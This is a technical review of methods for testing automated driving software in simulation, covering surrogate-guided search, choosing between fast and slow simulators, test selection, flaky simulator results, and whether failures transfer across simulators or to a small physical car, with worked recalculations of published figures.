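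Many errors fall outside a range of plus or minus e, because e is only their average size. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 42% are larger than e. A simulation would then almost never show a failure if its predicted score was 8, but would show one about 20% of the time if its predicted score was just above 2. A cautious tester could use 2e, which would reduce the risk of missing a failure at the edge of the range to about 5% but require more simulations.

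Jodat and colleagues used an aircraft autopilot, a network traffic controller and several smaller benchmark models, rather than driving systems, to learn rules that describe when a system fails. Engineers can use these rules to discard failures that result from impossible demands, such as asking an aircraft to climb with its nose pointing down. On average, the rules classified 83% of tests correctly.

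*Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) tests a method called SAMOTA on a driving system. SAMOTA runs most of its evolutionary search on predictions from surrogate models, but it simulates every scenario that it finally proposes. A bad prediction therefore wastes a simulated drive but cannot add a false verdict to the results.

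1. SAMOTA simulates a small first set of scenarios and stores the results.
2. For each safety requirement that no test has broken yet, it trains three kinds of surrogate and combines them, giving more weight to those with smaller errors.
3. It runs an evolutionary search on the combined predictions. For each requirement, it keeps the scenario with the most dangerous predicted score and the one with the most uncertain prediction.
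4. It simulates these scenarios and stores the results.
5. It groups the most dangerous fifth of all stored tests into clusters, trains a separate surrogate for each cluster, and searches for a still more dangerous scenario nearby.
6. It simulates those scenarios too, then returns to step 2.

The uncertainty in step 3 is the largest disagreement between the three predictions for scenario x,

δ(x) = max |yᵢ(x) − yⱼ(x)|.

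Simulating the most uncertain scenario may not reveal a failure, but it improves the surrogates where they know least.

The system under test was Pylot, a modular driving stack, in the CARLA simulator. Each simulated drive took five to ten minutes, so a two-hour search could run only a few dozen. The many-objective searches FITEST and MOSA completed about five generations in that time and did no better than random testing. SAMOTA completed more than 800 generations, nearly all of them using predictions instead of simulations. A randomly picked SAMOTA run found violations of more of the six requirements than a randomly picked run of another method 74% to 82% of the time, depending on the method and counting ties as half.

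Without data from earlier tests, SAMOTA trailed MOSA for the first 40 minutes. When Ul Haq and colleagues gave it a database of past tests, it led from the beginning, but after 80 minutes the two versions of SAMOTA were level. The database appears to be the same kind as the 587-test database from an earlier experiment. Running that many tests at five to ten minutes each would take 49 to 98 hours. That is far too long for a head start of about an hour, so using such a database makes sense only if the developer already has it.

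Surrogates also need scenarios that a few numbers can describe. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, by the same three researchers, leaves SAMOTA out of the comparison with MORLOT because building accurate surrogates for sequences of up to 2,500 actions would be unrealistic.

### Choosing between a fast and a slow simulator

SimFusion, the method behind the braking test described at the beginning, predicts whether a test will have the same verdict in a fast, simplified simulator as in a slow, detailed one. It does not predict how the car will drive. Sorokin and colleagues argue that agreement between the simulators is easier to learn than the behaviour of a whole driving system.

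1. Before the search, the tester runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and labels each one "agree" or "disagree".
2. A classifier learns to estimate the probability of agreement, C(s), from the parameters of scenario s.
3. During the search, a new scenario runs in the fast simulator if C(s) is above 0.8 and in the slow one otherwise.
4. The search uses the resulting score to breed new scenarios, whichever simulator produced it.
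5. Afterwards, the tester repeats any failures from the fast simulator in the slow one and counts only those that recur.

The threshold is high because a false pass in the fast simulator is more harmful than a false failure, which wastes some time. With a false pass, the search misses a real failure and may also discard a promising scenario.

Sorokin and colleagues tested two driving stacks. They ran Autoware Mini through the crossing-pedestrian and cut-in scenarios, with CARLA as the slow simulator, and FrenetiX, a motion planner also used in a research van, through highway lane changes in BeamNG.tech. Each test took between a quarter and just over half as long in the fast simulators as in the slow ones.

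Over 592 scenarios, the fast and slow simulators gave the same result 78.5% of the time for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of these matching results were passes. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators, and the fast simulators reproduced at most about a quarter of the failures in the slow ones. A fast simulator of this kind can therefore filter out harmless scenarios but is a poor tool for finding failures by itself.

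The researchers ran six campaigns for each scenario and method, all with the same evolutionary search. The surrogate in their comparison follows the approach of Jodat and colleagues. The table gives the average number of failures per campaign, confirmed in the slow simulator.

| Scenario | Length of campaign | Fast only | Slow only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 3 h | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
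| Car cutting in | 2.5 h | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change | 6 h | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

Averaged over the three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as slow-only testing, with 31% fewer slow runs, and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate. Its advantage over slow-only testing varied widely by scenario, with 3.2 times as many failures for braking but only 1.4 times as many for the car cutting in.

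SimFusion's failures were also more varied. Sorokin and colleagues grouped all the failures into clusters by features such as speed and distance. SimFusion covered 88% to 100% of the clusters, compared with 60% to 83% for slow-only testing. In the braking scenario, the surrogate found twice as many failures as slow-only testing but covered only 11% of the clusters, so most of its extra failures were probably close variants of each other.

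SimFusion's lead over the surrogate is doubtful on the highway. The paper describes all of SimFusion's advantages as statistically significant with large effects, but its table of individual runs shows that the surrogate found 16 to 56 failures per highway run and SimFusion found 37 to 48. If one run of each were picked at random, the SimFusion run would have more failures about 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected if there were no difference. SimFusion was much more consistent, but six runs do not show that it finds more failures.

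### How much the learned choice contributes

To check whether the classifier mattered, Sorokin and colleagues replaced it with a random choice between the two simulators, which needs no training data. SimFusion, which uses the classifier, found 17% more failures than random choice for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. Mixing the simulators therefore seems to account for roughly 70% to 80% of the improvement over testing with only the slow simulator, and the classifier for the rest.

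The classifiers' accuracy helps explain this. When the braking classifier predicted that the simulators would agree, it was right 79% of the time in cross-validation, barely above the 78.5% of Autoware Mini's scenarios in which they agreed overall. The highway classifier was more informative. Its predictions of agreement were right 74% of the time, compared with an overall agreement rate of 62.3%.

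Sorokin and colleagues also reran a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator, this time in the slow one. In the braking scenario, 20% of them failed, and on the highway 16% did. A braking campaign included about 168 fast runs, so SimFusion may have missed up to 34 failures while finding 247. On the highway, it may have missed up to ten while finding 44.

It is harder to explain why mixing simulators helps so much. SimFusion did not run many more tests, so the extra testing time from faster runs does not seem to be the main reason.

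| Scenario | Slow only: tests | Slow only: share failing | SimFusion: tests | SimFusion: share failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 360 | 21% | 410 | 60% |
| Car cutting in | 320 | 40% | 305 | 58% |
| Highway lane change | 70 | 23% | 118 | 37% |

In the braking scenario, SimFusion ran 14% more tests than slow-only testing and found more than three times as many failures. In the cut-in scenario, it ran slightly fewer tests but still found more failures. Most of the gain in both cases therefore came from better test scenarios, although the classifier only chooses which simulator runs each one, not the scenario itself.

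Sorokin and colleagues suggest that using both simulators finds more failures because each gives the search a different landscape to explore. That could be part of the explanation, but the surrogate learned only from the slow simulator, and 53% of its braking tests also failed, even though it evaluated fewer scenarios than slow-only testing. Something else may therefore have limited the slow-only search. Since MORLOT's apparent advantage came from a single collision setting, it would be worth having another group repeat this experiment before relying on the factor of two.

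### Paying for the training data

The failure counts leave out the time needed to train the classifier. For Autoware Mini, running the training scenarios in both simulators took 7.4 hours, more than twice as long as a braking campaign.

A three-hour braking campaign with SimFusion found 247 failures, or one every 44 seconds. Sorokin and colleagues spread the 7.4 hours over their six campaigns. Their table lists 1,481 failures across the six, so this adds 18 seconds per failure, for a total of 62. If a developer ran only one campaign, the total would be 10.4 hours, or 152 seconds per failure. Slow-only testing took 142 seconds per failure and needed no training. A second campaign would lower SimFusion's average to 98 seconds.

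More generally, let F be the one-off training time, B the length of a campaign, and q the number of failures found with the method divided by the number found without it. Over K campaigns, training pays for itself when

K > F / (B(q − 1)).

| Comparison | q | Campaigns needed to repay 7.4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Braking, SimFusion against slow-only | 3.24 | 2 |
| Cut-in, SimFusion against slow-only | 1.38 | 8 |
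| Braking, SimFusion against random choice of simulator | 1.17 | 15 |

The last row matters most to a developer who already has both simulators. Choosing between them at random gives most of the benefit immediately, and the classifier would take about 15 braking campaigns to catch up. This estimate assumes that the 17% advantage Sorokin and colleagues report for Autoware Mini as a whole also holds for braking alone.

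The 7.4 hours may also cover both of Autoware Mini's scenarios. If each scenario took half of that time, SimFusion would beat slow-only testing in the first braking campaign and by the fourth cut-in campaign, but would still need eight braking campaigns to overtake random choice.

The published figures also exclude the time needed to confirm the fast simulator's failures, but this makes less difference. Even if all 168 fast runs in an average braking campaign had to be repeated in the slower simulator, the time per failure, excluding training, would have risen only from 44 to about 64 seconds.

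The surrogate also needs training data. Sorokin and colleagues report that it took 99 seconds per failure including training, which would mean SimFusion took 37% less time. However, adding the full 7.4 hours to the surrogate's six braking campaigns gives only 93 seconds per failure, and the surrogate used only the slow half of the data. With training included, SimFusion therefore probably saves a third of the time or less, unless fitting the surrogate took a long time.

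### Leaving out tests that will probably pass

A developer with many existing tests can predict which ones will fail and run only those. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2022) presents SDC-Scissor, which does this for lane keeping. SDC-Scissor describes each road by features that can be computed without simulation, such as its length, the number of left and right turns, and the sharpest bend. A standard classifier then labels the road safe or unsafe.

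With logistic regression, SDC-Scissor predicted the outcome of 70% of the tests correctly. It caught 80% of the failing tests, and 65% of the tests it selected failed. These figures imply that about 48% of all the tests failed and that the classifier wrongly selected about 39% of the passing ones. Selection therefore raised the share of failing tests among those simulated from about 48% to 65%, which made each simulated drive about 1.4 times as likely to find a failure.

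The speed-up would be only slightly larger if failures were rarer. At a failure rate of 5%, a classifier with the same error rates would find about 1.9 times as many failures per drive as random selection. However rare failures become, the speed-up can't exceed 80/39, or roughly 2, because the classifier lets through 39% of the harmless roads along with 80% of those that cause failures. A larger speed-up would require a classifier that rejects more of the harmless roads.

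Accuracy figures for such classifiers can also mislead. An earlier preprint with the same title, *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2021), reports an accuracy of up to 93.4%. In the 2022 data, BeamNG.AI failed on 96% of roads when set to drive recklessly. A classifier that labelled every road unsafe would be 96% accurate there but would not let testers skip any simulations.

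In the 2026 doctoral thesis *Testing Deep Learning Systems* (University of Milano-Bicocca), Ali looks for tests that repeat each other. The method cuts each road into straight sections, left bends and right bends, then groups sections that have a similar shape and make the car behave similarly. It compares behaviour by how much the speed, steering and rate of turning varied, and how far the car strayed from the lane centre. It keeps up to three examples from each group and picks a small set of roads that together contain all the examples.

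Ali applied this to 32,580 roads in Udacity's simulator, with the steering networks DAVE-2 and Chauffeur. The smaller test sets cut simulation time by an average of 89% for DAVE-2 and 88% for Chauffeur, although the thesis describes the saving as up to 89%. The smaller sets kept 73% of DAVE-2's known failures and 75% of Chauffeur's.

Random selection would find far more failures than the thesis estimates. In one campaign, the method selected 147 of 973 tests, and the thesis estimates that random selection would find 0.17% of the failures. A random 147 tests would contain about 15% of them on average. The thesis seems to have divided the expected number of failures by the number of tests instead of the number of failures. The method still does well in the correct comparison, since a selection of 11% of the tests that keeps 73% of the failures finds about 6.6 times as many as a random selection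 of the same size.

This result depends on measurements of how the car behaves on each road, which a tester of a new system would not have. To get them, the tester must first run the complete collection, which takes more than 100 hours and already shows which roads fail. The method is meant for later versions of the same system. When Ali used only the shape of the roads, which requires no earlier runs, the selected tests kept at most about a quarter of the failures.

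Reordering the tests is safer than leaving some out, because the failures that selection would miss can still turn up later. Ali's method runs the selected roads first, starting with those that have difficult bends or that previously led to unsteady driving or failures, and runs the rest when there is time, such as overnight. In most campaigns, the first ten tests included more than half of the failures. But the ranking gave extra points to roads where failures had already occurred, and the evaluation then counted those same failures, so this result does not show how quickly the method would find new ones. Ali acknowledges that using a model's own behaviour to choose its tests is partly circular.

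### When the system changes

All these predictors learn from one version of a driving system, and an update can make them wrong without warning. Suppose the car in the braking example now takes 0.7 seconds to react instead of 0.5. The speed above which it hits the pedestrian drops from 16.4 m/s to about 15.2. The straight-line surrogate still predicts a comfortable gap at 15.5 m/s, so the tester skips that test and records a pass. The error estimate does not help because it also comes from the old version. Retraining after each new drive may not help either, because the tester only simulates scenarios near the old limit and may never run the ones where the surrogate is now wrong.

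SimFusion's classifier can also go out of date, even though it never predicts how the car drives. If an update makes the perception software worse, more failures will appear only in the slow simulator, and the old classifier will send some of those scenarios to the fast simulator. If the update makes perception better, the simulators will agree more often, and the old classifier will send some scenarios to the slow simulator unnecessarily.

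How much a predictor's performance drops depends on how the driving system changes. Birchler and colleagues found that SDC-Scissor performed worse when they trained it on one driving program and tested it on another. Ali's method was less affected by a change of network. Tests selected for DAVE-2 using Chauffeur's behaviour kept 70% of DAVE-2's failures, and tests selected for Chauffeur using DAVE-2's behaviour kept 74% of Chauffeur's. Both figures are only a few percentage points lower than with the network's own data. Two versions of the same network would probably differ less than DAVE-2 and Chauffeur do, but neither study tested successive versions.

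This affects how many campaigns can use the same trained classifier. Sorokin and colleagues' six braking campaigns all tested the same system. A developer who retrains the classifier for each new version, and runs only one campaign per version, would spend the full 7.4 hours on training for every campaign. That developer might do better using only the slow simulator or a random mix of simulators.

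A spot check can show whether retraining is necessary. The tester picks 30 tests at random from those the predictor would skip and runs them in the slow simulator. If all 30 results match the predictions, the error rate among skipped tests is below 10% with 95% confidence. At 30 seconds per drive, this takes 15 minutes. In the braking scenario, where 20% of the sampled pass predictions were wrong, this check would almost certainly have found at least one missed failure.

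## Do failures found in one simulator occur in another, or on the road?

A scenario can fail in one run and pass in the next, and a failure in one simulator may not occur in another or on a physical car. The spot check above doesn't account for this, because it treats the slow simulator's result as correct. In the comparisons below, between a third and nine tenths of failures recurred when researchers changed the platform. Confirming a failure takes extra drives, which leaves fewer for finding new ones.

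### Different verdicts from the same scenario

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) show a flaky CARLA test in which the car avoids a bicycle in one run and hits it in another. To measure how common this is, they generated 1,000 random scenarios for each of four set-ups and 100 for a fifth, slower one, then ran every scenario ten times, which took about 1,900 hours. The table gives the share of scenarios that passed in some runs and failed in others.

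| Set-up | Time per run | Staying in lane | Distance to other vehicles | Distance to fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's built-in driver | 1.5 min | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| Pylot in CARLA | 5.6 min | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| TransFuser in CARLA | 12 min | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG.AI in a town with traffic | 2 min | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG.AI on an empty road | 1 min | 1% | – | – | – |

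The last two rows use the same simulator and the same driver, so the simulator alone does not explain the high rates. In traffic, small differences between runs have more chances to change the result. BeamNG also offered no way to specify the types of the other vehicles, so some of the repeated town scenarios may not have been identical. The low rate on the empty road is consistent with the results of Birchler and colleagues, who found that 1% to 5% of their lane-keeping tests were flaky and discarded them.

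Results varied even though Amini and colleagues fixed the random seeds where they could and made the simulators advance in step with the driving system. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, suggest several other causes. Parallel tasks can finish in a different order, and some code may follow the computer's clock instead of simulated time. Rounding also matters, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

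Such differences are usually harmless, but they can change the result when a test is close to the pass/fail limit. In the braking example, the car stops in time at any speed below about 16.4 m/s. If a timing difference delays its reaction by one 0.05-second step, the limit falls to about 16.1 m/s. A test at 12 m/s passes either way, but one at 16.3 m/s fails if the reaction is delayed. Search algorithms are designed to move towards this limit, so they may produce more flaky tests than random generation does.

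Osikowicz and colleagues ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, a successor to TransFuser. In 40 of them (31%), the number of safety violations changed between runs. In one scenario, the car met another at a junction and, depending on the run, passed safely, collided with it, or got stuck. In another, the car drove through a street barrier every time because of a software bug, but the simulator recorded anything from zero to five collisions. The same check on 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, found no differences, even in the vehicles' paths. The CARLA results come from an older version, and CARLA's developers say later versions are more repeatable. However, *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) still describes significant non-determinism in several common simulators.

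Discarding runs that look wrong would not solve the problem of flaky tests. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one with a physically impossible event, in which the streets disappeared beneath the car. In 11 others, a vehicle became unstable, for example by suddenly spinning. The remaining 28 showed ordinary driving that turned out differently from run to run, such as a car that sometimes failed to move when the light turned green.

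### What repeated runs cost

With a limit of 100 tests, running every scenario five times allows only 20 scenarios. If 4% of scenarios fail, and do so on every run, the chance of finding at least one failing scenario drops from 98% to 56%.

Running every scenario once and repeating only the failures takes far fewer drives than repeating every scenario. With the same 4% failure rate, 100 drives would cover about 86 scenarios and four more runs of each failure. However, a flaky scenario may pass the first time and never get a second run. A scenario that fails in 30% of runs has a 30% chance of failing in one drive and an 83% chance of failing at least once in five. But running five different scenarios of this kind once each would produce 1.5 failures on average, so new scenarios are a better use of the time than repeats when the goal is to find failures.

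The results of Amini and colleagues are consistent with this, although they emphasise the opposite point. In 1,000 random tests of Pylot, running each test ten times revealed 66 scenarios in which the car came too close to another vehicle, while running each test once revealed only 19. But the repeated runs took 10,000 drives instead of 1,000, so single runs revealed almost three times as many failing scenarios per drive. For lane keeping in the BeamNG town, single runs revealed 3.6 times as many per drive.

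The corresponding figures for CARLA's built-in driver are hard to believe. The car supposedly came too close to another vehicle in 645 scenarios when each was run ten times, but in none when each was run once. If that many scenarios failed at least once in ten runs, at least 6% of single runs should have failed too.

Once the search has found a failure, rerunning the scenario helps to estimate how often it fails. If it fails in all of five runs, its true failure rate is above 55% with 95% confidence. If it passes all five, the rate is only known to be below 45%, at the same confidence. A developer checking whether a software update has fixed an intermittent failure therefore needs many more than five runs.

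Repetition also changes how much guidance is worth paying for. If a tester runs every scenario R times but chooses it only once, the break-even rule becomes

g/(R × c) < r − 1.

If a drive takes 60 seconds and r is 1.3, running each scenario five times raises the limit on guidance from 18 to 90 seconds per scenario.

### Predicting which tests are flaky

Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict flakiness from one run, using the scenario's parameters and its scores. The classifiers predict whether a score will vary by more than 5% of the largest variation seen for that score. They do not predict whether the verdict will change.

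The best classifiers reached an F1 of 85% for CARLA's built-in driver, 82% for Pylot and 96% for BeamNG. F1 combines the share of flaky tests caught with the share of flagged tests that are actually flaky, so a high value is easier to reach when most tests are flaky. At least 65% of the tests with CARLA's built-in driver had a noticeably varying score, so labelling every test flaky would already give an F1 of 79% or more. Doing the same for Pylot would give at most about 59%, which makes Pylot's 82% more convincing than the 85% for CARLA's built-in driver.

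To measure how many drives the predictions save, Amini and colleagues compared three ways to rerun 1,000 tests. The first ran every test ten times. The second ran each test at least twice and continued only if the scores differed noticeably. The third used the classifiers to decide whether to continue.

| Set-up | Always ten runs | Simple rule | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's built-in driver | 10,000 | 5,323 | 4,420 |
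| Pylot | 10,000 | 7,391 | 3,631 |
| BeamNG in the town | 10,000 | 4,153 | 4,396 |

The classifiers and the simple rule found similarly dangerous scores, though neither matched ten runs every time. For Pylot, the classifiers needed 3,760 fewer drives than the simple rule, saving about 350 hours. But collecting their training data took 10,000 drives and more than 900 hours, so they would save time overall only by the third campaign of this size. In BeamNG, the simple rule needed fewer drives than the classifiers and no training.

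### The same pedestrian test in two simulators

A failure that recurs every time a test is run may still come from the simulator. *Towards a Review on Simulated ADAS/AD Testing* counts 181 simulators in the literature, which differ in vehicle physics, sensors and graphics. Borg and colleagues repeated the PeVi pedestrian-warning tests in PreScan and in Pro-SiVIC, another commercial simulator, to see how much this matters. They simplified the scene to a straight road with no buildings or pedestrian shadows, and used the same search algorithm and version of PeVi in both simulators.

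The researchers ran 40 searches of 150 minutes in each simulator, and each search returned ten scenarios. PreScan produced 229 safety violations in 400 scenarios, and Pro-SiVIC produced a similar number, 236. The researchers then ran the scenarios from each simulator in the other.

| Search in | Repeat in | Violations found | Violations that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Pro-SiVIC | 229 | 78 (34%) |
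| Pro-SiVIC | PreScan | 236 | 212 (90%) |

In 106 of the 151 violations that did not recur in Pro-SiVIC, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close, so the simulators must have moved them differently. In the other 45, the situation was still dangerous, but PeVi detected the pedestrian.

A 100-hour search in Pro-SiVIC found 212 violations that also occurred in PreScan, while a 100-hour search in PreScan found 78 that also occurred in Pro-SiVIC. A tester with two simulators could search briefly in each, and rerun the violations in the other, before deciding where to search. PreScan may be more prone to violations in the kinds of scenario found in Pro-SiVIC, so the 90% does not mean that Pro-SiVIC is more realistic.

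The decision trees used to explain the failures also gave different conditions for failure in each simulator. The only consistent finding was that PeVi missed the pedestrian in every generated scenario with a car speed of at least 72 km/h. An engineer using one simulator might therefore have tried to fix a problem that did not appear in the other.

High overall agreement between simulators does not guarantee that they agree on failures, because the agreement may consist mainly of tests that pass in both, as in Sorokin and colleagues' comparison of fast and slow simulators.

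### Requiring two simulators to agree

One way to reduce false alarms is to report only failures that occur in two simulators. Suppose 5% of scenarios would fail on the real car, and each simulator detects 80% of these but wrongly reports failures in 10% of the rest. With one simulator, only 30% of reported failures would be real. Requiring both simulators to agree raises that share to 77% if their errors are independent, but it also increases the share of real failures missed from 20% to 36%. In practice, two simulators may share simplifications, which would make their agreement less informative.

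The second simulator only needs to run the scenarios that fail in the first. In this example, those are 13.5% of scenarios, so running them again adds 13.5% to the number of drives and gives the same list of failures as running every scenario in both simulators.

Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, propose a method called digital siblings, which combines results from two simulators. They generate roads for testing lane-keeping separately in the Udacity simulator and BeamNG, then run each set in the other simulator. They group the roads by shape and driving behaviour and predict a failure probability for each group, counting a failure only where the simulators agree.

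Biagiola and colleagues checked these predictions on a third platform, a digital twin (a simulation built to reproduce one specific vehicle) of a small electric car. The combined prediction matched the twin's failures better than either simulator's prediction alone. This is encouraging for a company that cannot afford a twin of its own car. However, the twin is also a simulation, so the result does not show that the failures would occur on a road.

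### Searching in two simulators at once

Digital siblings can use much of their search time on failures that later turn out to occur in only one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) introduces MultiSim, which is meant to avoid this by running every new road in two simulators during the search. It gives each road four scores: the car's greatest distance from the lane centre in each simulator, the difference between those distances, and how much the road differs from earlier ones. The search therefore favours roads on which the car drifts equally far in both simulators over roads on which it drifts far in only one.

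The study tested three lane-keeping systems: DAVE-2; ViT, a vision transformer; and TCP, which also receives a planned path. It used the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, which simulates a small radio-controlled car. A failure counted as valid if it recurred in all five repeat drives in every simulator that the search had not used. This test checks whether a failure is independent of the simulator, not whether it occurs on a road.

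On average, 70% of the checked MultiSim failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in one simulator. MultiSim's rate depended heavily on which simulators it used. With BeamNG and Donkey, it was about 98% for both DAVE-2 and ViT but 26% for TCP. With BeamNG and Udacity, the rate for TCP was 80%. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the right pair depends on whether a system fails mainly because of the car's movement or because of the camera images. A tester may not know this beforehand.

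Part of MultiSim's lead over single simulators may come from how failures were checked. A failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in all ten drives, five in each of the other two simulators. A MultiSim failure had already occurred once in each of two simulators and had to recur only in all five drives in the third. A road with the same 90% failure rate in all three simulators would pass the five-drive check 59% of the time but the ten-drive check only 35% of the time.

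A method can have a higher valid rate without finding more valid failures. For DAVE-2, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures in six hours as the best MultiSim pair, but it also found many more invalid ones, so MultiSim mainly saved the work of sorting valid failures from invalid ones. For TCP, the two pairs that included Udacity found more valid failures than any single simulator. The table shows roughly how long each method took to find its first valid failure, averaged over runs, with ranges across the different simulators or pairs.

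| System | One simulator | Digital siblings | MultiSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 81–92 min | 121–204 min | 127–200 min |
| ViT | 133–185 min | 125–156 min | 123–216 min |
| TCP | 124–167 min | 96–128 min | 64–85 min |

Single simulators were fastest for DAVE-2 and slowest for TCP. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, since ViT and TCP had only six runs per method. The table also leaves out the time spent confirming failures, which was a little over 25 hours, compared with about 1,395 hours for the searches. Given how little time confirmation took, searching in one simulator and confirming the failures in others seems a reasonable default, unless a trial shows that few of them are confirmed.

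Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from a road's shape whether BeamNG and Donkey would disagree, so that MultiSim could skip those roads. They report that valid failures per run rose by 38% on average, but most of that gain came from TCP, where they rose from 4.1 to 8.3. They rose from 23.0 to 25.3 for DAVE-2 and from 15.5 to 15.8 for ViT.

The classifier learned from ten earlier runs for each system. If those runs had the usual length, the condition for offsetting the training data is K > 10/(q − 1), which would take about ten further campaigns for TCP and about 100 for DAVE-2.

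The simulators were likely to disagree on roads where the system neither clearly passed nor clearly failed. On these roads, a small timing difference can also change the result. A tester with time to confirm only a few failures could therefore start with those closest to passing, or report each failure's margin so that engineers can see which are most doubtful.

### From simulation to a small physical car

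In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco and colleagues compared simulated and physical driving, using the same small car and track as in their later comparison of test levels. They matched the simulator's track, camera and steering range to the physical ones. They then trained three steering networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) separately for each environment, using 30 laps of human driving in each.

In 50 ordinary laps per network, all the cars stayed on the track. The steering angles of the simulated and physical cars were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions were not. The physical car followed a less smooth path and made more frequent corrections. Comparing steering angles alone would have made the simulator seem more faithful than it was.

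To provoke failures, the researchers altered the camera images in 19 ways, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. Testing three networks this way gave 285 pairs of laps.

| Result of the lap | Simulation | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the track | 88 | 79 |
| Left the track but recovered | 45 | 15 |
| Left the track and did not recover | 152 | 191 |

The simulated and physical cars failed a similar number of times, but the physical car was less likely to recover. The researchers gave each lap a severity score based on whether the car recovered and how early it left the track. The score was the same in both environments for 58% of the pairs, worse on the physical car for 27% and worse in simulation for 15%.

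Combining two of the paper's tables gives a rough estimate of how often a lap's result in simulation matched its result on the physical car. About 91% of the laps that failed in simulation also failed on the physical car, but the failure rate was high overall, at 72% of all physical laps with altered images. A pass in simulation was less reliable, since 25 of the 86 laps that passed there, or 29%, failed on the physical car.

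Attacks designed to fool the networks transferred differently. The researchers calculated a fixed pattern that, when added to every image, pushed the steering to one side. In 20 of 36 pairs of laps, the result was as severe on the physical car as in simulation, and in the other 16 it was less severe. The researchers suggest that noise in real camera images weakens the pattern. A tester who looked for such attacks only in simulation would probably overestimate the danger.

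These percentages should not be applied directly to a full-size car. The small car drove at no more than 5 km/h on one indoor track without traffic. Software altered the images in both environments, so the physical tests contained no real fog or rain. Because each network had one version trained on simulated images and another trained on real ones, some of the differences may come from the training instead of the simulator. Stocco and colleagues used a small car because testing the limits of a full-size one is expensive and dangerous, which is also why evidence of this kind is scarce.

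### Choosing physical tests with simulated ones

Simulation can help testers choose which physical tests to run, even when its pass/fail results are unreliable. Stocco and colleagues took the 86 laps that had passed in simulation and used 64 predictions per image to measure how uncertain the network was during each lap. They then selected the laps with uncertainty above the median for that network.

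The 42 selected laps included 21 of the 25 that failed on the physical car. A random selection of the same size would have included about 12, so the ratio of the two, r, is roughly 1.7. The car's steering and its distance from the centre of the track did not help with the selection.

This extra computation is worthwhile because each physical test took about five minutes. By the break-even rule, guidance saves time if it takes less than 216 seconds per physical test. A simulated lap of the 11-metre track lasts only about eight seconds at full speed. Even if the uncertainty calculation made each lap several times slower, running two simulated laps for every physical test would still save time.

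However, skipping 44 five-minute tests saves 3.7 hours, not the 13 hours the paper reports. The median also came from the laps used to evaluate the method, and a tester with a new car would not know whether half was the right share to skip.

### Making simulated images look real

Another way to reduce the gap is to make the simulator's images more realistic. Stocco and colleagues used CycleGAN, an image-translation network, to make simulated images resemble those from the physical car's camera. They used the translated images to train a second network to estimate the physical car's position on the track. Its estimates were off by 2.3 centimetres on average, about 4% of the track's width, so the translated images evidently kept the shape of the road. The researchers suggest translating images during simulated drives as well.

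In a closed loop, the translation would have to run on every image before the driving system could respond. If each of the 1,200 images in a 60-second drive took 50 milliseconds to translate, translation would add a minute to the simulation. Diffusion models, which build up an image in many steps, are usually slower. At one second per image, they would add 20 minutes.

Translating the simulator's images into realistic ones slows every drive, but the results may be more likely to hold in another simulator or on the road. Unlike guidance, translation does not help the tester choose scenarios. It takes less computation to search with the simulator's ordinary images and translate only when repeating the failures. That order would miss failures that occur only with realistic images, so the tester should also repeat a sample of passing scenarios with translated images.

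If the network that generates the images moves a lane marking or removes a pedestrian, the driving system may fail because its input is wrong. Better images also don't correct errors in the simulated vehicle's physics, which caused many of the differences between PreScan and Pro-SiVIC.

### What confirmation takes in practice

Adding a second simulator can take more engineering effort than computing time. Borg and colleagues moved PeVi and its tests to Pro-SiVIC during a two-month research visit, with help from the lead developer of the original study. The connection to Pro-SiVIC lost about a fifth of its messages, so they ran each scenario there 20 times and used the most frequent result. They also had to run the two simulators on separate computers because of licence restrictions. The MultiSim researchers needed two computers for BeamNG and Udacity as well, because BeamNG required Windows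 and Udacity would not run on their Windows machine.

These were small systems on simple roads. Sorokin and colleagues note that complete driving stacks are usually tied to one simulator, and that none can yet move freely between simulators. A developer of such a stack may therefore have only one simulator and need to rely on repeated runs and physical tests.

The digital-siblings study describes a similar constraint in industry, where carmakers outsource much of their testing to smaller companies. These companies use general-purpose simulators because they lack access to a detailed digital twin of the car, which can take up to five years to develop.

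Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 random scenarios ten times each before a test campaign to measure flakiness. This takes 25 hours if each drive lasts five minutes, or two and a half hours for a 30-second braking test. If no scenario's verdict changes between runs, the tester can run most scenarios in the campaign once.

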